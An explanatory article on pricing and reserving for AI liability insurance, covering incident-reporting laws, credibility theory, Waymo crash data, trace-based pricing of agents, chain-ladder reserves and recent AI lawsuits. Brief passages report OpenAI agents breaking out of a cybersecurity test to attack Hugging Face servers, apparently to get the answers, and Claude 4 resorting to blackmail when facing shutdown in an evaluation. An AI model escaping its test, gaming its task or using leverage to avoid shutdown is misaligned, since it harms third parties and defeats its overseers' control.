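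Tasks are probably the most workable unit of use for now, sorted by type and by the agent's permissions, much as motor insurers separate taxis from family cars. The insurer would need access to the client's logs. Trout and colleagues recommend that premiums follow the volume of AI use, and that insurers get the figures from model providers. They also cite anecdotal evidence from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's partners that a firm's use tends to jump when it moves from a trial to everyday operation. If that happens in the middle of a policy year, a premium based on last year's headcount won't reflect the increase.

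### What the law makes companies report

A legal duty to report AI incidents could create a record of them, as parish registers did for deaths. Several such duties now exist, but they cover only a small part of the data an insurer needs.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident." Under the text published by Counsel Stack, they have 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. KPMG's examples of such incidents include a model that deceives its developer to evade control, theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophic risk that comes about. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths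 or $1 billion in damage.

Few insurance claims would come near that. A hospital or bank that only uses a model does not have to report its mistakes under the law, however much they cost. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but not the cost or how much the model was in use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027.

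An early case showed how high the threshold for reporting an incident is. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a state official told a hearing in August the attack had not met the reporting threshold. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether California's law or the similar ones in New York and Illinois would have required a report.

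OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), likewise concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. A shorter deadline brings reports in sooner but doesn't widen the range of events that companies must report.

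The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It also includes a reporting requirement for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and those reports would be much closer to ordinary liability claims. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, in some cases to August 2028. Trout and colleagues note that much of the information will go only to regulators in any case.

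Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database of near misses at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. They model it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots report their own mistakes in confidence. The database would help engineers find out what goes wrong, but it would be less useful for setting a price because the number of reports would depend on people's willingness to submit them. Trout and colleagues accept that voluntary reporting has limits and also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

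Insurers are the most likely source of dollar amounts, since they learn what a claim cost and can ask the client how much it used AI. American malpractice insurers have pooled claims against anaesthetists since the late twentieth century, and doctors used the findings to change their practice. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, a rate based on a proper count of exposure. They say the claims project played a major part in the improvement, though better monitoring equipment came into use in the same years. US law already allows insurers to pool claims data on AI in the same way. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes to profit from keeping its data private.

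## Estimating a loss rate from few events or none

An insurer new to AI cover has few or no claims of its own. Actuaries who price accidents and liability have long supplemented thin records with the experience of a wider group, a method they call *credibility theory*. It works tolerably well for a class of customers that has had a few losses. A class with no losses is harder to price, and some researchers now propose to fill the gap by testing the AI systems themselves.

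### Weighing a small record against a larger one

In the pool of 1,000 firms, which averages one loss per 100 firms a year, the insurer might find that law firms had 8 losses in 400 firm-years, a rate of 2%. Law firms may really be riskier than the rest. But a trade with an ordinary 1% risk would have 8 or more losses in 400 firm-years about one time in twenty, so an insurer that compares twenty trades of that size should expect about one to have that many losses by luck alone.

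Credibility theory gives the law firms' own rate a weight, Z, between 0 and 1. The remaining weight goes to the rate of the wider group, here the whole pool:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

In 1970 the Swiss actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published what became the standard formula for the weight:

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

The exposure behind the trade's own rate is w, here 400 firm-years. K is the variance that luck causes in the losses from one unit of exposure, divided by the variance of the true rates across trades (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). K is therefore in units of exposure, and a trade with exposure equal to K gets a weight of one half.

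For rare, independent losses at a rate of 1%, the variance from luck is about 0.01 per firm-year. If the true rates of different trades have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, their variance is 0.005², or 0.000025, and K is 0.01 ÷ 0.000025 = 400 firm-years. The law firms' record then gets a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is 1.5%. If the insurer has reason to think that trades are more alike, with half that standard deviation, K rises to 1,600 firm-years, the weight drops to 0.2, and the same eight losses give an estimate of only 1.2%.

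The American actuary Arthur Bailey (1950) observed that standard statistical methods tacitly assumed that nobody knew anything before making the observations, whereas credibility procedures weigh new knowledge against what people already know. These procedures need a value for K, which an insurer usually estimates from the same data. With only a few groups to compare, that estimate can be badly wrong.

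### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Driverless taxis are among the few AI systems with public counts of both accidents and use. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, all with the automated driver in control. Waymo's cars drove roughly 116 million miles in four cities over that period, which gives 5.59 crashes per million miles.

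| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.455 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.394 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.315 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.115 | 6.1 |

For Austin the calculation is:

0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 crashes per million miles

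Austin had the worst record of the four cities, but it had so few miles that its estimate is about the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles. The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, which is more than any of the cities had.

That K is surprisingly high for cities with dozens or hundreds of crashes each. If a city's crash count varied only by chance, the same method would put K below one million miles, and even Austin's record would get a weight of about 0.9. But Jang measured how much the crash rate varied within each city, between quarters and between software versions, and found far more variation than chance would explain. If the underlying rate keeps changing, even a large number of past crashes predicts next year's crashes poorly.

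Some of that movement may come from the mileage figures. Waymo publishes running totals, such as 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Jang interpolated between totals like these and divided the miles among the cities according to each city's share of all miles to date. This method assigns too few miles, and so too high a crash rate, to a city where the service has recently grown faster than elsewhere, which could explain part of Austin's figure. Jang considers 100 to 130 million miles possible for the four cities together. With 648 crashes, the overall rate could be from 5.0 to 6.5 per million miles.

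A liability insurer also needs a count of claims, because it pays only when someone makes one. The regulator's data include every reportable crash, whoever caused it. Jang cites an earlier study by Swiss Re and Waymo, which found nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving, or 0.43 per million miles. That is one claim for every 13 reported crashes. Even if the mileage were exact, the 6.1 for Austin would need a large adjustment before an insurer could use it to set a premium.

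### Separating the city from the software

The credibility formula treats all of a city's miles as alike, although Waymo changed its software during the period. Jang therefore fitted a second model, which builds up each crash rate from several parts:

log(crash rate) = baseline + features of the city's roads and driving conditions + city effect + software version effect + city-and-version effect

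Parts that are added on the logarithmic scale are multiplied on the ordinary scale. Statisticians call the model *hierarchical* because it treats the effects of individual cities as coming from a common distribution, whose spread it also estimates, and does the same for versions. Each estimated effect starts near zero and moves away only as far as the data justify, which serves the same purpose as Z.

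The city effects were small, all within 10% of the baseline, but the version effects were much larger. The main release, which accounted for about 99% of the crashes, had an effect of 1.81, meaning a crash rate about six times the baseline (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1). The other two releases had crash rates less than half the baseline. Taken at face value, cars running the main release crashed 14 to 16 times as often as cars running the others.

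That is hard to believe. The other two releases account for only six or seven crashes between them, and the public figures do not break mileage down by version. The gap may come from miles credited to the wrong release. Insurers of other AI systems should expect the same problem, since a client's logs may record how many tasks its agent did but not which version of the model did them.

Jang tested the approach by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model that assumes one rate for all cities does very badly. The other three cities averaged 7.4 crashes per million miles, so it would predict about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134. Jang scored each model by its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model made the actual counts; scores closer to zero are better. The common-rate model scored −133, and the model with separate city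 effects scored −28.

Much of that improvement comes from allowing for more uncertainty. A model that allows cities to differ assigns probability to a wide range of counts, so a surprising city lowers its score less. Jang also tried giving more weight to data from cities that resemble the one left out, judging resemblance by street layout, population and the crash records of human drivers. The three versions scored about −30, no better than treating all cities as equally alike. Jang's simulations, which assume that the measure of resemblance is correct, suggest that it would take about twelve cities to detect a benefit reliably.

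### Why the forecasts for new cities look too low

An insurer needs the model most when Waymo enters a city where it has no record. Jang produced forecasts for three such cities. The last column of the table adds a correction explained below.

| City | Median forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Median × 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |
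| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |

The intervals are very wide. For Miami, the upper end is about 250 times the lower end, and no insurer could set a price from that range alone. The medians are more surprising, because all three are well below 2.9, the rate in Phoenix, the safest of the four cities. Jang matched Boston mainly to San Francisco, where the rate was 7.0, but the forecast for Boston is 1.18.

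The likely explanation is that the formula for new cities adds the baseline, the city's features and the city effect but leaves out the version effect. It therefore forecasts crashes for a hypothetical release of average quality, while nearly all the crashes in the data came from a release with six times the baseline rate. Multiplying the medians by 6.1 brings all three within the range of the existing cities' rates. The omission probably also widens the intervals, because the data determine the sum of the baseline and the main release's effect much more precisely than either term alone.

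Jang also shows how the forecasts would change after a first million miles with 0, 1 or 3 crashes, and treats one crash as roughly the expected result. At the rate of the four existing cities, five or six crashes would be expected. An insurer that relied on the median for Boston would have set its crash frequency at about a sixth of the likely figure and would have discovered the error only from the claims.

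### What a clean record is worth

The Waymo data include crashes, but when a class has had no losses, its observed loss rate is zero, and an insurer can't charge a premium of zero. Statisticians can quickly set an upper limit on the rate with the *rule of three*. If an event happens at a steady rate r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably compatible with no losses in n years is about 3 ÷ n.

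Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years. Suppose an insurer has seen no event in that time like the poisoned coding assistant in Gen Re's example, which hit 4,000 policyholders at once. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 events a year. Four years without such an event are thus compatible with an average of three catastrophes every four years and a run of good luck, but also with one catastrophe every thousand years.

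To get a single figure for a price, actuaries can combine the record with a prior, a statement of what they believed beforehand. The convenient choice for event rates is the *gamma distribution*, because it works as though the insurer had already watched for b years and counted a events. The average estimate after the real observations is:

(a + events observed) ÷ (b + years observed)

The weight on the real record is years ÷ (years + b), which is the credibility formula with b in place of K.

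An insurer that wants to assume as little as possible can use the *Jeffreys prior*, which sets a to one half and b to zero. After four years without an event, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 events a year, or one every eight years. An insurer with a firmer view might start from one event in 20 years, or one in 200. In Gen Re's example, each affected policy pays up to $2 million, and ordinary cyber incidents cost $5,000 per policy per year. The table shows how much the catastrophe would add to that annual cost for a client that uses the assistant, if every such policy paid the full $2 million.

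| Starting belief | Estimated events a year after four clean years | Expected loss per policy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.125 | $250,000 |
| 1 event in 20 years | 1 ÷ 24 = 0.042 | $83,000 |
| 1 event in 200 years | 1 ÷ 204 = 0.0049 | $9,800 |

The data are the same in every row, so the 25-fold difference in price comes entirely from the prior. The four clean years lower the estimate by only 2% for an insurer that began with one event in 200 years. The Jeffreys prior leads to a premium that no client would pay, even though it looks neutral.

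Years of light AI use without an event are weak evidence about the risk under heavy use, because even the upper limit of 0.75 events assumes a constant rate. In the index by Trout and colleagues, use grew 4.5-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. If use and risk both grew at that pace for four years, nearly four-fifths of the exposure so far would fall in the last year, and the coming year would bring 3.5 times as much exposure as those four years combined. The upper limit for the coming year would then be about 10 events. If the risk only doubled each year, as recorded incidents did, the limit would be about 3.

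### An estimate of mid-air collisions in 1955

In the early 1950s, air travel was growing quickly, and the president of the Insurance Company of North America wanted to know how likely two airliners were to collide in flight. In the American Academy of Actuaries' account, this had never happened, so a strict reading of the record would have given a probability of zero. The company's chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, looked at data on airline accidents in general and answered in January 1955 that, other conditions remaining equal, the company should expect "anything from 0 to 4" collisions over the next ten years. Jaffe (2013) gives the same figures and specifies that they were for collisions between two airliners.

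Collisions involving only one airliner were well known. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *CAB Midair Collisions Report* (1961) counted 32 mid-air collisions involving airline aircraft between 1938 and 1960, 22 of them fatal. Longley-Cook was therefore estimating the frequency of a rare form of a familiar kind of accident.

*Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (2015), a later reconstruction, uses only the fact that there had been no such collisions in the previous five years. If every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, five years without a collision give an average yearly probability of 1 in 7, with a plausible range from 0 to 39%. That average implies 1.4 collisions over ten years, well within Longley-Cook's range. The agreement is partly luck, since a different prior would have given a different answer.

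On 30 June 1956 a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon. According to *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, from the FAA (the US aviation regulator), their planned routes crossed at altitudes 2,000 feet apart, but both aircraft ended up at 21,000 feet. Two more airliners collided over New York in December 1960. Two collisions fit the forecast of 0 to 4, although a range that wide was likely to be right. The estimate was useful mainly because it stopped the company from treating the risk as zero. Conditions also changed midway through the ten years Longley-Cook had been asked about. The FAA describes the Grand Canyon disaster as a major factor in the creation of its predecessor in 1958 and in large changes to air traffic control.

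Insurers of nuclear power stations did something similar with even less evidence. Trout and colleagues report that the insurers estimated about one serious incident, such as a partial core melt, per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

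These two cases don't prove that actuaries are good at such guesses, because successes are more likely to be remembered than wild misses. But the aviation guess was solidly based on records of related accidents, and AI insurers have something comparable for severity. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so, and that the same is true of data breaches and bad financial advice. Frequency is harder to estimate from employees' mistakes, because an AI agent makes different ones and may repeat them thousands of times before anyone notices.

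### Using test results in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose to get the missing frequency from tests. They begin with the expected loss:

severity × probability × usage

They then multiply it by factors for the system's safeguards, the client's industry and the chance that many clients suffer losses together, and divide the result by 1 minus the profit margin. The probability comes from performance evaluations, which run the client's system through realistic tasks and count the failures. Testers also deliberately attack the system (*red teaming*) to find out how much damage it could be made to do. This helps them estimate severity but not frequency, because the attackers are looking for failures.

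Suppose an insurer tries out a client's agent on 2,000 sample tasks and finds four errors of a kind that would cost the client's customers about $50 each. The client runs 600,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is:

$50 × (4 ÷ 2,000) × 600,000 = $60,000

With a profit margin of 10% and no other adjustments, the premium is about $67,000. But this estimate is based on only four errors, so the expected loss could be anywhere from about $16,000 to $154,000 from sampling error alone. More tests would narrow this range cheaply.

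If the same agent also makes a $1 million mistake once in every 10 million tasks, the expected loss rises by another $60,000 a year, as much as all the small errors together. By the rule of three, the insurer would need 30 million tasks without such a mistake to be reasonably sure that it happens no more often than that, and the client would take fifty years to run that many. The insurer can therefore use ordinary testing to price the frequent, cheap failures, which a client could often afford to bear itself, but testing reveals very little about the rare, expensive ones for which the client most needs insurance. Red teaming may show that the expensive mistake is possible, but not how often it happens.

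Tests have two advantages over claims records. They measure the system as it is now, and they apply to one particular system, while an industry average would hide the difference between a well-guarded agent and a poorly guarded one built on the same model. Insurers in other fields have already used technical assessments to set premiums. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

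### Pricing an agent from its log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go a step further and price individual tasks. They use the agent's *trace*, the log of every action it took, and turn it into an expected loss as follows:

1. Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading a file, editing it, deleting it or sending a payment.
2. Fixed rules score each action for irreversibility, for how much it could affect, for uncertainty, for timing and for how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data counts as zero.
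3. The scores combine into one figure for the task, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the riskiest.
4. A formula converts that figure into a probability of failure.
5. The insurer multiplies the probability by the cost of a failure for that type of customer, after taking account of the deductible and the policy limit.

In the worked example, a coding agent repairs a date error and updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions carry no risk, and nearly all of the risk score comes from the database update. The average action scores 0.070 and the riskiest 0.621, so the task scores 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290, which the formula converts to a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium, including a large charge for bad outcomes, is $12,324. Few companies would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one routine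 repair. The example is a good illustration of the method, but its probabilities are placeholders.

Xu and colleagues' main result comes from a simulation of 25,000 tasks. Charging every customer the same price missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while pricing from traces missed it by $569. But they generated the traces from the true probability of failure, with a little random noise added, so a method that estimates risk from traces was bound to do well. The method also priced each task from that task's own trace, whereas a real insurer would have to set the premium from traces of earlier tasks.

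The fairest test used 5,000 real traces from coding agents, with records of whether the agent had completed its task. When a failed attempt was paired with a successful one, the trace score ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, and a neural network trained on the same traces got 68%. So traces contain some information about failure, but much less than the simulation suggests.

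The dollar figures are assumptions too. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

| Type of task | Assumed chance of failure | Assumed average loss | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,000 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $290 |

A firm that gave an agent one financial task every working day would expect to lose about $19 million a year at these rates. Xu and colleagues checked the scale of the losses against 31 public events, including the $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost through faulty software in 2012, but events that make the news are a poor guide to the average failure. An expert reviewed the labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 unchanged. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, this supports the labeling rules but not the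 loss amounts. They present the results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as rates to charge.

The traces may prove more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding traces, Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that sends a task for human review whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. The rule stopped 19% of tasks and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Stopping every task that used a dangerous type of tool sent 26% of tasks to review and left larger losses. These savings also depend on the assumed losses and on how many mistakes a reviewer is assumed to catch. But deciding which tasks to review mostly requires ranking them correctly, which is easier than knowing how much each would lose.

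### From a failed test to a claim

An insurer that bases a price on tests assumes that the system will behave in use as it did under examination. Trout and colleagues note that an AI system which refuses a harmful request at first often gives way by the tenth attempt, so short tests can make it look safer than it is. Other tests make a system look more dangerous than it is because they create situations that rarely arise. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, mentions an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail when faced with being shut down. Zhu treats such findings as evidence of how losses could occur, not as loss experience. They give an insurer reason to ask what a client's agent can access, but they don't provide a loss rate for calculating a price.

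Clients would also have a reason to tune their systems to the tests once their premiums depended on the results. If the tests then understated failures, the insurer would undercharge every client.

Credibility theory lets an insurer use test results without trusting them completely. The insurer starts with the tested rate instead of the group rate, then gives the client's own experience more weight as it accumulates. Suppose the tested error rate is 0.2% of tasks, K is 1 million tasks, and the client's first 600,000 tasks have an error rate of 0.3%. The weight on experience is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 0.375, and the new estimate is just under 0.24%. K now depends on how far real error rates tend to differ from tested ones. Nobody knows that yet for AI agents, because estimating it requires many clients with both test results and records of later errors.

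A client may also change its system during the year. If it switches to a new model after 450,000 of the 600,000 tasks, only the last 150,000 are direct evidence about the model it will use next year, and the weight on experience drops from 0.375 to 0.13. The old test result is also out of date. Trout and colleagues recommend frequent retesting, for example every quarter, and Xu and colleagues suggest a new assessment or a new premium after a major upgrade. These measures keep the price current, but the insurer never builds up a claims record long enough to rely on instead of tests.

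Finally, most failures never become claims. In customer service, Xu and colleagues found that an agent could fail its task by doing too little, because the rules prevented it from acting. The customer may be annoyed but has usually lost nothing that an insurer would pay for. Waymo had about 13 reported crashes for every liability claim. The equivalent figure for AI agents could be 10 failures per claim or 10,000, and the premium changes in proportion. An insurer could measure it by testing every client's agents at the start of a policy and recording the results alongside the claims.

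## Reserving for claims that have not been reported

In the pool of 1,000 firms, two losses were still unreported at the end of December. A real insurer has to estimate that number from how claims arrived in earlier years, and insurers of AI have hardly any such data.

### The chain ladder

Suppose an insurer has sold one kind of policy for three years. At the end of each year, it adds up the losses reported so far, meaning what it has paid plus what it estimates it still has to pay on the claims it knows about. The table shows these totals, in millions of dollars, grouped by the year in which the losses happened. Figures in italics are projections.

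| Year of loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year two | 120 | 180 | *198* |
| Year three | 140 | *210* | *231* |

The known figures form a triangle. The most common way to fill in the rest is the *chain ladder*, which assumes that recent years will grow as earlier ones did:

1. From the first year-end to the second, losses grew by a factor of (150 + 180) ÷ (100 + 120) = 1.5.
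2. From the second to the third, they grew by 165 ÷ 150 = 1.1.
3. Year two should therefore reach 180 × 1.1 = 198, and year three 140 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 231.
4. The insurer has yet to hear of (198 − 180) + (231 − 140) = 18 + 91 = 109.

The insurer sets aside $109 million, on top of what it still owes on known claims. The example assumes that no more claims arrive after the third year. For long-tail liability, the insurer would need further growth factors from much older years.

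Part of the $109 million may be for claims already reported. In 1972 the actuaries Bornhuetter and Ferguson argued in *The Actuary and IBNR* that IBNR should include not only unreported claims but also any increase in the cost of known claims beyond the insurer's first estimate. Actuaries often use the term in this wider sense.

Most of the reserve, 91 out of 109, depends on the single figure of 140. If one $10 million claim had reached the insurer in January instead of December, that figure would have been 130, and the projected total for year three would have been $16.5 million lower.

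### Starting from expected losses

The method that now carries Bornhuetter and Ferguson's names is less sensitive to such accidents. Suppose the insurer expected losses of $300 million for year three when it set its prices. Losses normally grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 after the first year-end, so about 61% (1 ÷ 1.65) have usually been reported by then and 39% have not. The insurer applies the second share to the losses it expected:

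$300 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.65) ≈ $118 million

Adding the $140 million already reported gives a total of $258 million. The next table shows how the two methods' estimates change with the first-year figure for year three.

| Reported after 1 year | Chain-ladder reserve | Bornhuetter–Ferguson reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 118 |
| 70 | 46 | 118 |
| 140 | 91 | 118 |
| 280 | 182 | 118 |

Bornhuetter–Ferguson is a form of credibility weighting. The total of 258 equals 0.61 × 231 + 0.39 × 300, where 0.61 is the weight on the insurer's own record and equals the share of losses it has usually heard about by that date. This weight rises each year until the original expectation no longer matters.

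Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended starting from expected losses when data are thin, when claims take many years to arrive, or when the type of insurance is new. They also thought this was the more prudent choice when an insurer was unsure which method to use, because both methods should give similar answers in a stable business. They advised insurers unsure of their expected losses to pick a high figure, though not so high that the tax authorities would object.

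The method's weakness is that it adjusts slowly when losses are worse than expected. If the true losses for year three were $600 million, about $364 million would normally be reported by the first year-end, leaving $236 million to come. The insurer would still set aside only $118 million. The chain ladder would set aside the full $236 million, and it is usually the better choice when claims are numerous and arrive in a steady pattern.

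### How wrong the reserve could be

Neither calculation gives a margin of error. *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) supplied one for the chain ladder, using the variation in past growth factors. The triangle above has no such variation because years one and two both happened to grow by exactly half, but the reserve is still uncertain.

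Suppose instead that year two had grown from 120 to 192. The two growth factors are then 1.5 and 1.6, and the combined factor is 1.55. For the growth of year three over the next twelve months, Mack's formula gives:

variance = 140² × 0.545 × (1/140 + 1/220) ≈ 125

The 0.545 measures how far the two factors differed from the combined one. The term 1/140 allows for chance variation in year three (process risk), and 1/220 allows for error in the combined factor, which is based on only $220 million of earlier losses (parameter risk). The standard error is the square root of 125, or about $11 million, on projected growth of $78 million.

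Mack found a standard error of 13% of the whole reserve on a fairly regular set of real claims. For mortgage guarantee insurance, which covers lenders against borrowers who default, the standard error was 26%, and for the newest year alone it was 133%. Losses in that business had grown from twofold to 25-fold between the first and second year-ends. The chain ladder projected the newest year by multiplying that year's first figure by about 127.

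Mack warned that these standard errors leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will not resemble the past. For AI insurance, this omitted error is probably larger than the standard errors themselves.

### Changes that affect every year at once

The figures 165, 180 and 140 lie on one diagonal of the triangle because the insurer recorded them at the same year-end. A change in the law, in inflation or in the way staff handle claims alters a whole diagonal and so affects several years of loss together. Actuaries call this a *calendar-year effect*, and it breaks the chain ladder's assumption that years of loss are independent.

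If a court ruling next year raises the cost of all unreported claims by half, the insurer will need $163.5 million instead of $109 million, and its reserves for both open years will be too low at the same time. The ruling will also distort the next triangle. Year three will grow to 245 instead of 210, a factor of 1.75, and averaging that with the factors for older years gives about 1.6. But if the ruling also raises the first figure for year four by half, the old factor of 1.5 is correct for that year. An actuary has to know about the ruling to choose between 1.5 and 1.6.

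A change in claims handling can instead make the estimate too high. If $20 million of year three's $140 million appears only because staff have begun to record claims sooner, the chain ladder scales up that amount as if it reflected more losses and overstates the total by $33 million.

Inflation in claims costs tends to accumulate unnoticed. Bornhuetter and Ferguson give the example of an insurer that grows by 30% a year and finds that losses from an old year are $200,000 higher than expected. A simple method that looks back only one year gives a next reserve of $1.95 million. But losses from the younger, larger years will probably also exceed expectations, so the insurer needs $3.04 million.

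American liability insurers face a similar problem now, as jury awards and settlements rise faster than general prices, a trend they call social inflation. Woleben and Zawacki (2026), analysts at S&P Global, report that losses in a broad class called "other liability" equaled 68.0% of premiums in 2025, the highest share in 21 years. The property and casualty industry as a whole made a record underwriting profit that year, so the trouble was hard to see in its overall results. The insurer CNA had the largest underwriting loss, $815 million, partly because it added to reserves for earlier years.

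Mack's longer paper, *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997), includes a test for calendar-year effects. One warning sign is a diagonal on which most of the growth factors are unusually high, or most are unusually low. Because the test uses only past diagonals, it can't detect the effect of a future court ruling.

The chain ladder also cannot project a new kind of claim, because it multiplies the claims insurers have already seen, and zero multiplied by any factor is zero. Bornhuetter–Ferguson can include such claims, but only if someone thought to add them to the expected losses. Asbestos is the extreme case, since the diseases appeared decades after insurers sold the policies.

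### How long AI claims have taken

Anthropic's copyright settlement followed this pattern on a shorter timescale. The company downloaded pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and authors sued in August 2024. In September 2025 the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. An insurer covering the copying would have seen no claims for two years or more, so a chain ladder would have projected none.

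Injury suits over chatbots have come faster. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) recounts the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The parents of the woman with epilepsy in the table allege in their complaint that she had followed a schedule from ChatGPT for reducing her medication, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

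| Harm | When it happened | Lawsuit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of pirated books by Anthropic | 2021 and 2022 | August 2024 | 2 to 3½ years |
| Death of Sewell Setzer III | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
| Death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| Death of a woman with epilepsy | 2026 | October 2026 | Under 10 months |

The copyright case took 13 months from suit to settlement. Dupré dates the settlement of Garcia's suit to 2025, which would be at most 14 months after it began. An insurer can learn something about delay from Garcia's case, but not about severity, because the settlement amount is not public.

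These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because a list from December 2026 can only include suits already filed. If half the victims of harm in 2024 sue within a year and the other half wait five years, every suit on file today comes from the first half. A death is also a harm that a family notices at once, unlike a rejection by a biased hiring tool.

The claims are also becoming more varied. In one week of October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covered five private complaints against the company and suits by eight US states. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits that week over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. In November, *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a suit claiming that Google's Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her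 suicide. In the epilepsy case, the parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence. Insurers therefore have several kinds of injury claim to allow for, at more than one developer.

### The state suits against OpenAI

The eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated actions. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June, and by October there were dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI responded that its product has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many others lack.

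These suits challenge the product's design, so they could cover several past years of use at once, as a calendar-year effect does. They also followed a large settlement in August 2026 between US states and Meta over the safety of children on social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, and *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) puts it at $16.7 billion. A settlement that size gives plaintiffs a new benchmark and may raise the cost of settling chatbot cases that were already open. An actuary would not have expected such an increase from earlier AI claims.

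If the OpenAI suits take as long as the states' litigation against Meta, which began in 2023, they will end in about 2029. An insurer may not owe the whole amount even then, because liability policies often exclude fines and some states forbid insuring against them.

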